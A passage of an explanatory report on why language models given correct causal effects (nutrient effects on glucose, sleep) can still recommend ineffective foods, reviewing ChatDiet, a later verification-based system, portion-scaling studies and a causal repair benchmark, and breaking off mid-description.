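# Why language models can give ineffective advice from correct causal effects

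## What it takes to act on a causal effect

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write plausible continuations and answers. People ask these models what to eat, which treatment to raise with a doctor, or how to get a loan after a refusal. A model can answer from general knowledge or from facts about the particular case in its prompt, the text it reads before it replies. In some systems those facts are causal effects, which are how much an outcome changes when someone deliberately changes something else. A causal input is one or more of these effects in a prompt.

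Suppose a person wants their blood glucose to rise less after breakfast. A language model receives the correct causal effects for this person: how much each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose and how much each gram of fibre lowers it. It then suggests a breakfast that raises glucose, even though its reply may repeat the correct numbers. *Personalized Causal Graph Reasoning for LLMs* (Yang and Rahmani, 2025), which builds a dietary adviser around a language model, reports failures of this kind.

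Language models can give ineffective advice even when the prompt contains the correct causal effects. *Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) attributes poor decisions to training on text, from which models learn correlations but not causes. That doesn't explain the errors here, because the causes are already in the prompt. The errors arise in going from the effect to the advice, and finding them requires a more precise definition of a causal effect.

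### Correlation and effect

Advice based on correlations in past records can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an invented example in which Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five and never notices it. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine; on other days both chances are 10%. Bananas have no effect on her migraines, but a diary would show migraines on about 65% of the days she ate one and 12% of the days she didn't. An adviser who relied on the diary would tell her to give up bananas. Yet if she resolved to eat one every day, or never to eat one, she would have a migraine on 26% of days either way. Suppose she gains one point for a banana and loses twenty for a migraine. Calculated from the diary, her expected score is about −12 if she eats a banana and −2.4 if she doesn't. Calculated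 from the causal effect, the scores are −4.2 and −5.2, so she should eat the banana.

Standard notation distinguishes the two calculations. E[Y | X = x] is the average of the outcome Y among cases where X happens to equal x. E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average Y would have if someone set X to x in every case. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains that the two differ because X and Y may share a cause that the analysis has not taken into account. Such a cause is called a confounder, and the potassium deficiency is an example. The effect of changing X from one value to another is the difference between the "do" averages for those two values.

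In diabetes care, a confounder can reverse the sign of an apparent effect. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which an automatic controller gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising. In the resulting records, each extra unit of insulin in a bolus (a single dose for a meal or a correction) is associated with glucose 7.5 mg/dL higher. When Namazi and Shakeri changed the dose themselves and held the patient's history and meals fixed, each extra unit lowered glucose by 3.3 mg/dL. For the slow background delivery of insulin, each extra unit was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher in the records, but lowered it by 11.5 mg/dL when they changed the dose themselves.

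### The structural causal model

The do-notation relies on a structural causal model, which Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define as a set of variables, a function that sets each variable's value from its direct causes and background factors, and a probability distribution over those background factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the equations with a gas grill. The gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the knob on high and the igniter pressed, the meat comes out well done. To work out do(Flame = low), one replaces the equation for the flame with the value "low" and solves the rest as before. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas knob stays on high because changing the flame does not affect what normally controls it.

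The simplest equation is linear, y = βx + u, where u stands for everything else that influences Y. In *The Causal Foundations of Structural Equation Modeling*, Pearl (2011) interprets β causally, so that increasing X by one unit increases Y by β units, whatever values the other variables have and whether the increase in X came from outside or arose by itself. Yang and Rahmani's nutrient effects have this form, with one coefficient per nutrient. This form is convenient for a prompt because each effect can be written as a sign, a number and a unit. It also assumes that every additional gram of carbohydrate has the same effect, whether it is the tenth or the hundredth.

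### The average and the individual

Pearl also shows how to apply such a model to a single person. Joe, a student, receives 0.5 units of assistance, studies for 1 unit of time and scores 1.5 on an exam. In the model, each unit of study adds 0.4 to the score and each unit of assistance adds 0.7. To find what Joe would have scored with twice the study time, one first subtracts the contributions of study and assistance from his actual score and treats the remaining 0.75 as a fixed trait of Joe's. One then sets study time to 2 and recomputes the score, which gives 1.90.

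In that model, an extra unit of study has the same effect, 0.4, for every student, and Joe differs from the others only in where he starts. The effect itself can also vary between people, so an average that is correct for a group can be useless to one of its members. *Individual variations in glycemic responses to carbohydrates and underlying metabolic physiology* (2025) describes a trial in which 55 people ate standard portions of carbohydrate while wearing glucose sensors. They ate a small helping of fibre, protein or fat before some of the rice meals. According to Digitale (2025), who reported on the trial for Stanford Medicine, eating fibre or protein first lowered the glucose spike only in the metabolically healthy participants, and had minimal effect in those with insulin resistance. Advice to eat fibre before rice could therefore be based on a correct average effect and still barely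 help someone with insulin resistance.

The average effect among people who share certain features, such as age or insulin resistance, is more specific than the population average but less specific than an individual's effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, take this conditional average as the usual target of effect estimation. Effects estimated in one population may also not carry over to another, and Pearl and Bareinboim work out the conditions under which they do. A causal effect is therefore correct only for particular people, and a prompt that doesn't say which people is incomplete even if the number is right.

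### From the effect to the advice

*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) places learning causal effects at an intermediate stage, before the decision. If there is only one possible treatment, it has no drawbacks, and the person wants to increase the outcome, the decision depends only on whether the effect is positive. Advice to a person usually has to take more into account than the sign of the effect.

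1. Identify the goal variable, which is the outcome the person wants to change, and the direction of the change. A question about preventing glucose spikes has to become a question about a quantity. Yang and Rahmani use the area between the glucose curve and its baseline in the period after a meal.
2. Read the sign and size of each effect on the goal variable. In Pearl's exam model, a unit of assistance adds 0.7 to the score directly and another 0.2 because assisted students study longer. Anyone who reads off only the 0.7 understates what assistance does.
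3. Work out what each available action would do. An action is something the person can actually do, such as eating a given meal.
4. Weigh costs and constraints: price, allergies, other health goals.
5. Choose among the actions that remain.
6. State the choice so that the person can follow it, with a food, a portion and a time. "Eat more fibre" hands the third step back to the person who asked.

A causal effect usually describes a change in a variable, but people cannot change the variable directly. Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, give the example of obesity and cancer. Nobody can set a person's body weight, but one can change a cause of it. If that cause also affects cancer by another route, as exercise might, the effect of weight on cancer is only part of the effect of that change. The same problem arises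 with meals, because people don't eat a gram of fibre by itself.

Costs can also change which effect matters. Fernández-Loría and Provost give the example of advertising, where an offer may not earn the most profit from the customers whose purchases it increases most. A firm that wants profit but ranks customers by the increase in purchases can choose the wrong customers even if its estimates are perfect.

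Their paper also argues that a good choice does not require accurate effect estimates. Suppose a firm wants to send an offer to every customer for whom it raises the probability of buying by at least one percentage point. If a customer's true effect is above that threshold, a large overestimate does no harm, but a slight underestimate that falls below the threshold leads to the wrong decision. They therefore judge a decision rule by its regret, the gap between the outcome under the best available action and the outcome under the chosen one. An estimation error that leaves the choice unchanged adds nothing to regret.

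Namazi and Shakeri used a simulator to measure both how well programs predict effects and how well they choose. They tested glucose forecasters, including neural networks and classical statistical models, but no language models. In each episode, a program forecast glucose under fourteen candidate bolus plans, and the researchers counted the plan with the lowest forecast risk as its choice. ARIMAX, a classical model, was best at predicting effects, with the direction after four hours right in 85.7% of comparisons. But it picked the best plan in only 6.25% of episodes, roughly what random choice would achieve. Glimmer*, a neural forecaster, got the direction right in 73.4% of comparisons and picked the best plan in 31.25% of episodes. A single fixed plan for everyone, selected with hindsight, matched the best plan in 47.5%. The scoring may have favoured large doses, because it stopped at four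 hours and ignored later low glucose. The forecasters' effects were also only partly right, unlike those in the breakfast example. Still, the ARIMAX result suggests that choosing well takes more than getting the direction of effects right.

### Three failures with the same symptom

The person asked for lower glucose and glucose went up. That result is compatible with three quite different histories.

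The causal effects behind the advice may have been wrong. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) examines a neural simulator that learned from patient records that insulin raises blood glucose overall, with a considerable rise five minutes after the dose, too soon for insulin to have had much effect. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (2025) explains how this happens. Patients take insulin when their glucose is high or about to be, so a flexible model trained only to predict the next reading learns to associate insulin with high glucose. Measuring predictive accuracy does not reveal the error. In an experiment described in the same paper, a neural forecaster predicted glucose substantially better than a rule-based controller but kept patients in the target range for markedly less time when it controlled their insulin. An adviser could reason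 correctly from effects like these and still recommend a dangerous dose.

Alternatively, the effects may have been correct, but the model misused them at any of the six steps above. This happened in the breakfast case, and the rest of this report is about this kind of failure.

Correct advice can also fail because the person does not follow it. Yang and Rahmani note that real results depend heavily on adherence, surroundings and changes in behaviour. Their evaluation computes what would happen if the person ate the recommended meal, so it excludes this failure by design, which is an advantage for studying misuse.

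Each failure needs its own fix. Better data will not help if the model ignores the data it already has, and even a careful model cannot help a person who skips breakfast. The failures can also hide one another. An exaggerated effect with the right sign may still lead to the best action, as in the advertising example, so a good result does not prove that either the effects or the reasoning were sound.

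### What "correct" can mean

An evaluator has to know that the effects a model used were correct before saying that the model misused them. The cleanest way is to use a simulator or a written rule system, such as a lender's scoring formula. The evaluator then has the reference model, which is the set of equations or rules that determine what would happen if the person followed the advice. For example, Namazi and Shakeri could run the same virtual patient twice, with the same history and the same later meals, and change only the insulin. The difference between the two glucose curves is the exact effect of that change.

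A person can't eat two different breakfasts at the same moment, so experiments compare groups to estimate the effect. These estimates can differ from the true effect. Pearl gives the example of ten imaginary students whose true average effect is 0.90. A well-designed randomised trial that assigns five of them to each condition gives an estimate of 0.68 because the trial is small.

Effects estimated for one person from everyday health records are even less reliable. Yang and Rahmani had about ten days of data per participant. For scoring, they treated the causal model fitted to each person's full record as the truth, but acknowledged that only intervention studies could supply the true model and that theirs left out sleep, stress and hormones. Hengist, Ong and colleagues (2023) show in *Imprecision nutrition?* how noisy such records can be. They gave 30 adults without diabetes the same meals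 twice, about a week apart, under controlled conditions. The two glucose responses to the same meal correlated at only 0.47 on one brand of sensor and 0.43 on another. On the first brand, the standard deviation of a participant's responses was 10.7 mg/dL for identical meals and roughly 12 mg/dL for different meals. Meals that ranked in the lowest third in the first week were 93% below average that week and 48% below average in the second. Some of this variation came from imprecision in the sensors.

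In health data, a "correct" effect is at best a good estimate, and one high reading after a recommended breakfast is weak evidence that the language model misused it. When the evaluator wrote the reference model, a single recommendation that does worse than an available alternative is enough to show a mistake.

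## A nutrition assistant that was given the right effects

The failure in the breakfast example comes from research on food chatbots at the University of California, Irvine. *ChatDiet* (Yang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case, in a chatbot built for a single volunteer. The team used three years of the volunteer's food logs and about two years of sleep, heart and activity readings from a ring to estimate how each nutrient affected the person's health the next day. They then put the estimates in a language model's prompt and had the model recommend food.

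ChatDiet has four parts. The personal model holds the volunteer's nutrient effects. To build it, Yang and colleagues used a causal discovery algorithm to infer from data which variables affect others, then estimated the size of each effect. The population model is a database of the nutrients in each food. The orchestrator, an ordinary program, selects the effects and foods relevant to a question and writes them into a prompt. The language model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, writes the answer.

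Suppose the volunteer asks how to get more deep sleep. The orchestrator first searches for nutrients that affect deep sleep, using BM25, a search method that scores text by the words it shares with the question. It then ranks foods by how much of those nutrients they contain per calorie and keeps the top ten. The prompt lists the effect of vitamin B1 on deep sleep as "14.3 per unit", with B1 in milligrams. It also lists the contents of each food, such as 38.8 kcal and 0.16 mg of B1 in a cup of cooked beet greens. The prompt instructs the model to recommend only foods on the list, to rely only on the effects and ingredients supplied, and to explain its recommendation step by step.

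The model could use these lines to calculate which of the ten foods is best. The B1 in a cup of beet greens adds 14.3 × 0.16, or about 2.3, to deep sleep, in whatever unit the data use. Adding the effects of the other relevant nutrients gives the cup's total effect, which the model could compare with the totals for the other nine foods. But the model is prompted only for an explanation, not for these calculations. The shortlist may not help much either, because word matching doesn't account for whether an effect is positive or negative. A food could make the list because it is rich in a nutrient that shortens this person's sleep.

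### What the 92% counts

Yang and colleagues report that ChatDiet's recommendations were effective 92% of the time. One volunteer was too few for a test, so they simulated a hundred people with 365 days of data each. Every simulated person had the volunteer's causal graph, which shows which nutrients affect which outcomes, but random effect sizes. The researchers asked ChatDiet for a food to increase heart rate variability for each simulated person, then did the same for overall sleep quality, REM sleep and deep sleep.

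The researchers then read all 400 answers. They counted an answer as correct if it explained the food by its nutrients and their effects, and those effects matched the simulated person's. For instance, ChatDiet might recommend acai berries because they are rich in vitamin E, and say that vitamin E lengthens deep sleep by 3.3408 per unit. That answer was correct if the stated effect matched vitamin E's effect for that person. ChatDiet scored 95% on heart rate variability, 93% on sleep quality, 85% on REM sleep and 95% on deep sleep. Of the 32 incorrect answers, 15 were about REM sleep.

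So the 92% measures how often the explanation agreed with the supplied effects, not how often the food would have worked, even in the simulation. An answer could pass by citing the benefit of vitamin E even if another nutrient in the same food did more harm than the vitamin did good. An answer also didn't have to name the best of the ten foods.

A chatbot without the volunteer's data recommended salmon for REM sleep because of its omega-3. With the data, ChatDiet reported that omega-3 reduced this person's REM sleep but still favoured salmon for its protein. Yang and colleagues present this as successful personalisation, but it is successful only if the protein in a portion of salmon adds more REM sleep than the omega-3 takes away.

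The test is still good evidence that even a model of gpt-3.5-turbo's generation could usually manage the earlier step of reading a sign and a number from the prompt. Because the effects were random, many of them probably went against ordinary nutrition advice, and the model usually reported them correctly anyway.

### The almond answer

Some of ChatDiet's answers contradicted the effects that they displayed. In the example that Yang and colleagues print, the model lists the person's calculated nutrient effects, then recommends almonds, citing a supposed link between the amino acid tryptophan and better sleep that the calculated effects contradicted. The researchers call this hallucination, the usual word for output that a language model makes up. But here the model had written out the right numbers and then apparently based its recommendation on a general claim about tryptophan that it had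 learned in training.

In another of the printed conversations, ChatDiet recommends almonds for REM sleep because vitamin E, valine and protein all have positive effects for that user. Whether almonds are a good recommendation depends on the effects, so a reader can't spot the error from the recommendation alone.

Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the 32 incorrect answers were contradictions of this kind. Some may have had other faults, such as leaving out the effects. The researchers also mention nonsensical recommendations for questions that name no factor in the data, but all 400 test questions named one.

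### A check before the answer

A year later, Yang and Rahmani described the failure in more general terms but did not say how often it happened. Their remedy was to simulate a recommended food's effects before showing the person the recommendation. *Causal MAS* (2025), a survey of systems that combine language models with causal methods, describes this simulation as also testing whether a different choice would work better.

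The system works in five steps.

1. It identifies the goal variable in the person's question, such as the rise in glucose over the two hours after a meal.
2. It searches the person's causal graph for paths that lead to the goal variable and ranks them by their estimated impact. In a linear model, the effect carried along a path is the product of the coefficients on it: effect of path = w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ. In Pearl's exam example, the 0.2 that assistance adds through study time is 0.5 × 0.4.
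3. It retrieves data on the nutrients in foods.
4. The language model recommends a food, using the top-ranked paths and the food data.
5. The system checks the food against the causal graph. In a linear model, the predicted change in glucose is the sum, over all nutrients, of each nutrient's effect multiplied by the change in its amount: Δy = β₁Δv₁ + β₂Δv₂ + … + βₖΔvₖ.

The fourth step has a weakness that ChatDiet didn't have. ChatDiet's prompt gave effects as numbers, but Yang and Rahmani's system turned them into phrases. In its prompt, carbohydrates would have a "strong positive" effect on glucose and rank first, and fibre would have a "moderate negative" effect and rank second. This keeps the sign and order of the effects but drops their sizes, and which food is better can depend on those sizes.

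Suppose one meal has 50 g of carbohydrate and 14 g of fibre, and another has 45 g of carbohydrate and 4 g of fibre. If each gram of carbohydrate adds 3 points to the glucose rise and each gram of fibre removes 1, the first meal scores 136 and the second 131, so the second is better. If each gram of fibre removes 2 points instead, the first meal scores 122 and the second 127, so the first is better. In both cases, a prompt could describe the effect of carbohydrate as "strong positive, ranked first" and the effect of fibre as "moderate negative, ranked second". A model given only these phrases lacks the information needed to pick the better meal, so some of its bad choices would be due to the prompt.

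### The glucose test

Yang and Rahmani tested the system on records from *CGMacros* (Das, Kerr and colleagues, 2025), which followed 45 adults for ten days. Some were healthy, some had prediabetes and some had type 2 diabetes. They wore glucose sensors and logged every meal. Yang and Rahmani used the 34 participants with complete activity data. They built each person's causal graph for the system from the first half of that person's records, and the reference model from all of the records.

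The language model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers asked for recommendations five times per participant, covering glucose over 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. The system couldn't recommend the same food to a participant twice, so some answers had to be second or third choices. The researchers scaled every recommended food to 500 kcal so that small portions would not have an advantage. This can produce odd servings, such as about thirteen cups of beet greens at ChatDiet's figure of 38.8 kcal a cup.

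The score is the mean glucose reduction. For each recommendation, the researchers took the person's average response to their usual meals and subtracted the reference model's predicted response to the recommended food. They then averaged the differences. A positive score means the recommended foods raised glucose less than the person's usual meals.

| System | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
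| Full system | 19.84 | 158.21 | 411.56 |
| Without verification | 19.16 | 1163.98 | 402.74 |
| Without path ranking | 23.88 | 952.34 | 367.02 |
| ChatDiet | 33.92 | 120.45 | 307.12 |
| Language model alone | 21.40 | 44.83 | −149.89 |

At two hours, the full system did best, ChatDiet came next, and the foods the model chose on its own raised glucose more than people's usual meals did. The model still did poorly when it was given general dietary guidelines and asked to reason step by step, scoring −79.61. At 30 minutes, both ChatDiet and the model alone did better than the full system. Yang and Rahmani attribute this to the variability of short-term responses, and the standard deviations at 30 minutes are indeed larger than the averages.

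Two of the one-hour figures can't be right. As printed, they mean that removing the verification step made the system seven times as effective and removing path ranking made it six times as effective, yet Yang and Rahmani write that the full system did best at one hour. A typing error is likely, but the obvious correction, deleting the first digit of 1163.98, leaves 163.98, which is still higher than the full system's 158.21. Only the two-hour column is usable for judging what each part contributed.

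The reductions are also smaller than they look. If the unit is mg/dL multiplied by minutes, as is usual for the area under a glucose curve, a reduction of 411.56 over two hours averages about 3.4 mg/dL, and the full system's lead over ChatDiet averages less than 1 mg/dL. Nobody could notice a difference this small after a single breakfast, because responses to identical meals vary by far more, as Hengist and colleagues found.

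Yang and Rahmani also had another language model, LLaMA-3 70B, compare their system's reasoning with ChatDiet's. It judged theirs more personalised in 98.43% of cases, and human readers agreed in 86.5% of a sample of 200. These ratings measure how well an answer appears to use personal information, so they don't show that the recommended food works.

### Rare failures or a weak check

The relevant comparison for misuse of correct effects is between the full system and the version without verification. Both had the same ranked effects and food data, and differed only in the check that Yang and Rahmani added to catch bad recommendations. Removing that check lowered the two-hour score by 8.82 points, or about 2%, while removing path ranking lowered it by 44.54 points, or about 11%. The most striking number in the table, −149.89, isn't evidence of misuse because it comes from the model alone,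 which had no personal effects to work with.

The 2% could mean that the model seldom chose badly or that the check seldom corrected a bad choice. The loss depends on how often the model makes a mistake, how many points each mistake loses, and what share of the mistakes the check corrects. If each mistake loses 100 points, a loss of 8.82 could come from a model that errs in 9% of recommendations and a check that corrects every error, or from a model that errs in 44% of recommendations and a check that corrects one error in five.

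The verification step may be unreliable. In the experiment, GPT-4o was prompted to analyse the causal relationships, recommend a food and then verify the recommendation. If the model did the verification itself, from the same verbal summary, it could easily repeat the mistake it was supposed to catch. A simulation run by a separate program would avoid this problem, although any errors in the causal graph would still affect it.

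However, frequent large failures are unlikely given the scores. Without verification, the two-hour score averaged 402.74, with a standard deviation of 86.54. If the standard deviation describes individual recommendations, a food that did worse than the person's usual meals would be more than four and a half standard deviations below the average, which would be very rare. If it instead describes each participant's average over several recommendations, those averages could include a few harmful recommendations.

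My reading would be too generous to the system if the reference model were wrong, because every score in the table depends on it.

### How far to trust the reference model

The reference model shares half of its data with the system's own causal graph. A badly logged dinner on the second day would distort both, and a recommendation that relied on the distortion would still score well. The overlap favours any system that has the personal effects over one that doesn't.

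The overlap is only partial, so the effects that the system passed to GPT-4o were not quite the same as those in the reference model. GPT-4o could reason perfectly from its prompt and still miss the best food, and no one could tell from the score whether the effects or the reasoning caused the miss. Giving GPT-4o the reference model's effects would have separated these two causes.

Each person's graph is also based on very few meals. Three meals a day for ten days makes about thirty, so the system had about fifteen to learn from. Yang and Rahmani used the PC algorithm, which keeps or removes a causal link based on statistical tests of whether two variables are related. With fifteen meals, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to pass the usual 5% threshold, and many real effects are weaker than that.

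The meals make some effects hard to separate. Das and colleagues supplied a protein shake for each breakfast and a restaurant meal for each lunch, on a fixed schedule, and left only dinner to the participants. This has an advantage over ordinary food logs, because people's moods and habits could not influence what they ate at breakfast and lunch. But in the first five days, only one breakfast and one lunch were high in fibre, and both were also high in carbohydrate, protein and fat. If glucose rose less after those meals, the breakfast and lunch data gave little indication of whether fibre, protein or fat was responsible, so any analysis would have had to rely on the dinners to tell.

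The choice of sensor matters too. Each participant wore two brands at once, and among healthy participants average glucose was 84.89 mg/dL on one and 122.36 mg/dL on the other. Subtracting a baseline removes a constant gap between sensors, but not a difference in how they track the rise after a meal. Das and colleagues also trained a model to predict the two-hour rise after breakfast from nutrients, blood tests and personal characteristics. For people who were not in its training data, the predictions correlated with the measured rise at 0.64, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

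Some of the same researchers have since moved away from fitting a separate graph to each person. *PerCaM-Health* (Khatibi, Farahani and colleagues, 2026), which Rahmani co-wrote, calls that approach unreliable because individual records are short, noisy and irregular. Its method learns one graph from many patients, then adjusts the strength of the links to fit each patient. The researchers tested the method on partly synthetic data with known causal mechanisms, because real health records rarely come with a complete causal graph to check against. It recovered the known graph and the direction of effects better than fitting a separate graph to each patient did.

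This criticism applies to the reference model in the glucose test as well as to the system. Nobody ate the recommended meals, so the predictions can't be compared with measured glucose. The 411.56 is best understood as measuring agreement with a second, somewhat better-informed estimate of each person's effects.

### What came after

Developers have long since replaced gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o with much stronger models, which may well do the arithmetic even though ChatDiet's prompt had no instruction to do it. The 92% and 2% figures therefore don't show how often a current model would recommend the almonds.

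Later work has mostly changed the design instead of repeating the tests. *MetaPlate* (Arefeen, Johnston and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) cites ChatDiet but uses an optimisation program to set the amounts of carbohydrate, protein and fat, and a language model to turn them into a meal. *Causal MAS* describes Yang and Rahmani's simulation step without testing it again. This line of research gives one printed example of the failure, the almond answer, and a general warning from Yang and Rahmani, but does not report how often the failure occurs.

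## Turning effects on single variables into the effect of a whole action

Researchers usually estimate causal effects one variable at a time, but a meal changes several variables at once. To advise on a meal, a model therefore has to add up the separate effects and compare the total with those for other meals.

### Four breakfasts and one score

Suppose a score describes how much a breakfast raises one person's glucose, and lower is better. Each gram of carbohydrate adds 4 points, each gram of fibre removes 6, and each gram of protein removes 1. These numbers are imaginary, but the signs for carbohydrate and fibre match real records. *Within-person modeling of postprandial glucose using multimodal wearable data* found that the same person's glucose was higher after meals with more carbohydrate and lower after meals with more fibre, while protein made almost no difference. (Those are associations,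 so they may not equal the causal effects.)

The person can keep their usual breakfast or switch to one of three others.

| Meal | Carbohydrate | Fibre | Protein | Score | Change from usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 45 g | 4 g | 12 g | 144 | – |
| A | 50 g | 12 g | 15 g | 113 | −31 |
| B | 20 g | 7 g | 20 g | 18 | −126 |
| C | 60 g | 10 g | 8 g | 172 | +28 |

The usual breakfast scores 4 × 45 − 6 × 4 − 1 × 12 = 144. Meal B is the best available, and it lowers the score by 126 points.

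A model can get all three effects right and still recommend A. Fibre lowers glucose and has the largest effect per gram, so the model picks the meal with the most fibre. A does help, but it provides only 31 of the 126 points of attainable benefit, about a quarter. The model's explanation could still be entirely true, since A has three times as much fibre as the usual breakfast and fibre does lower this person's glucose.

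Meal C would do harm. It might be a big bowl of wholegrain cereal with fruit, which many people think of as healthy, and it has more than twice the fibre of the usual breakfast. The extra 6 g of fibre removes 36 points, but the extra 15 g of carbohydrate adds 60 and having 4 g less protein adds another 4.

The effect per gram is a poor guide to which meal is best because these meals differ by far more grams of carbohydrate than of fibre. Carbohydrate ranges from 20 g to 60 g, which makes a difference of 160 points. Fibre ranges from 4 g to 12 g, which makes a difference of 48 points. So which meal is best depends mostly on carbohydrate, even though a gram of fibre has a larger effect.

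A model could also choose B without doing this arithmetic, by picking the meal with the least carbohydrate. To rule that out, an evaluator could add a fifth meal with 15 g of carbohydrate, 1 g of fibre and 4 g of protein. It has less carbohydrate than B but scores 50.

A model with the right totals must still compare them, and some models make choices that contradict their own numbers. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), superficial cues predicted the smallest models' choices between two items better than the numbers those models gave for the items, while the numbers were the better predictor for larger models.

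### Scaling to the portion

Half a bowl of C scores 86, which is better than a full serving of A. A model that uses the wrong portions can therefore rank the meals wrongly even if every effect it uses is correct.

Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu (2026), in *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights*, tested this step on its own. They asked seven downloadable models for the energy in 168 foods, each at nine stated weights from a quarter of a typical amount to four times that amount. The correct answer is always proportional to the weight. They summarised each model's answers with an elasticity β, which means that multiplying the weight by k multiplies the estimate by about k^β. A β of 1 is correct, while at a β of 0.7, doubling the weight raises the estimate by only 62%.

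All seven models scored below 1, four of them between 0.548 and 0.709. Those four were close to correct for the typical amount, but they overestimated the energy in a quarter of that amount by 47% to 130% and underestimated the energy in four times that amount by 20% to 34%. They had read the weight correctly, and when asked separately, they knew the energy per 100 g with median errors of 11% to 21%. The probabilities that the models gave to possible answers suggest that their estimates were biased toward the energy of a serving they remembered. In about three-quarters or more of the small-portion and large-portion questions, the middle of the distribution lay between the energy of that serving and the correct product. Averaging several answers from the same model would not remove this kind of error.

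The models were much more accurate when the prompt included the energy per 100 g. Six of the seven then came within 5% of the correct product in 94% to 97% of answers. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, did so in 23%, and in 28% of its answers it repeated the figure for 100 g as if it were the energy in the portion.

This is good evidence that most models can multiply a supplied effect by a supplied amount. It also means supplying only the effects may not be enough. If a prompt gives the effect of carbohydrate per gram but leaves the model to estimate the carbohydrate in a large bowl of cereal, the estimate could be too low, and the bowl would look safer than it is. This is a guess about carbohydrate, because Riccio and colleagues measured only energy, though the arithmetic is the same. They also tested only single foods and no commercial models. The four weakest models did much better when told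 to think step by step, with elasticities between 0.921 and 1.041. When a program multiplied each model's own figure per 100 g by the weight, the estimate was exactly proportional to the weight, and the only remaining error was in the model's figure.

The conversion can also go the other way, from nutrient amounts to food. Arefeen and colleagues gave five language models numerical targets for carbohydrate, protein and fat and had them propose meals to match. The optimisation program that set the targets kept predicted peak glucose at or below 140 mg/dL in 66% of cases. Meals from Gemma 4 26B typically missed the carbohydrate target by about 0.2 g and met the glucose limit in 70% of cases, while meals from GPT-5.4 missed it by about 4 g and met the limit in only 32%. The program searches for the smallest change that reaches the limit, so many of its targets probably put predicted peak glucose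 right at 140 mg/dL, where a few extra grams of carbohydrate are enough to exceed it.

### When adding gives the wrong total

The sums above assume that each effect is a direct effect, meaning the effect of changing one variable while holding the others fixed. A total effect also includes the effects that the variable has through other variables. In Pearl's exam model, the total effect of assistance already includes the gain from extra study, so adding that gain separately counts it twice.

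Models can confuse direct effects with total effects. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 experimental data from 15 simulated systems and asked which variables affected the outcome directly. When the experiments had held the other variables fixed, the model found exactly the right set in 14 systems. When the experiments had let the other variables respond, and so measured total effects, it found the right set in 9. The data were accurate in both cases, and the model could run more experiments. A prompt that lists effects without saying which kind they are can lead a model to make the same mistake.

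Foods add another difficulty because removing a nutrient usually means removing a food. Suppose the beans in meal A contain 10 g of carbohydrate, 5 g of fibre and 4 g of protein. Leaving them out also removes the fibre and protein, so the score falls by only 6 points, rather than the 40 expected from removing the carbohydrate alone. Replacing the beans with toast containing 15 g of carbohydrate raises the score by 54 points. *Identification and Estimation of the Average Causal Effects Under Dietary Substitution Strategies* makes the general point that the effect of eating less of a food depends on what replaces it.

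Nutrients can also interact, meaning that one changes the effect of another. According to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition*, fibre, protein and fat can alter both the size and the length of the glucose rise that carbohydrate causes. The glycaemic index measures how strongly the carbohydrate in a food raises glucose. In studies described in *The Glycemic Index Falls Short as a Carbohydrate Food Quality Indicator*, staple foods eaten with typical amounts of protein, vegetables and oil had an index 20% to 50% lower than the single foods predicted. Equal percentage reductions would keep the ranking of meals the same, but unequal ones can change which meal is the better choice. For example, a meal predicted to score 100 scores 80 if it comes out 20% lower, while a meal predicted to score 120 scores 60 if it comes out 50% lower.

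A linear effect also has no limit. By the formula, stirring 30 g of fibre powder into meal C lowers its score to −8 and makes it better than B. If the −6 per gram came from breakfasts with 4 g to 12 g of fibre, it isn't evidence about a breakfast with 40 g. Many treatments work best at a middle dose, and a model that relies only on "more is better" will recommend too much.

Effects can differ between groups of people, as with fibre before rice. *Insulin Resistance Modifies the Glycemic Impact of Carbohydrate Across Distinct Meal Contexts* analysed the CGMacros records and found that glucose rose more steeply with carbohydrate in people with higher insulin resistance at the breakfasts and lunches the researchers supplied, but not at the dinners people chose themselves. A difference in steepness doesn't change the direction of the advice. But if a treatment lowers the score by 20 points in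 half the population and raises it by 20 in the other half, the average effect is zero, and good advice depends on finding out which half the person is in.

Sometimes no single change is enough. A person's glucose may be high because of both their breakfast and a steroid medicine, so even the best breakfast will solve only part of the problem. A model that stops at the first helpful change will miss the rest.

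The supplied outcome may also differ from what the person cares about. Mixed meals tend to produce a lower but longer rise in blood glucose, so a meal can do well on a two-hour measure partly because some of the rise comes later. A model that minimises the two-hour figure would then use the numbers correctly but still not give the person what they wanted.

### Repairing a system with hidden causes

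The Active Causal Evidence and Decision Benchmark (*ACED*; Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) includes most of these complications. It tests agents, which are language models that act over many turns. In this benchmark, they run experiments and read the results.

In the repair suite, each task is a simulated production system, or "world", whose output has dropped. The setting might be a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward. The agent sees about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals with realistic names, but Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles at random, so knowing about real greenhouses doesn't help. Some controls, called levers, act on the hidden cause of the drop. Others relieve the symptoms, do harm or do nothing.

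In one greenhouse, the irrigation runs 12.1 times a day when the best setting is 25.6. This locks up nutrients, which the agent can't see, and damages the leaves. Canopy temperature and soil moisture vary with the yield only because all three depend on when the crop was planted. The best irrigation setting raises the weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre.

The agent has 15 experiments and 32 turns. It can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on 400 fresh units, or analyse its data with code. It then recommends a fix and explains the cause. A simulator applies the fix to the hidden model and calculates the benefit recovered:

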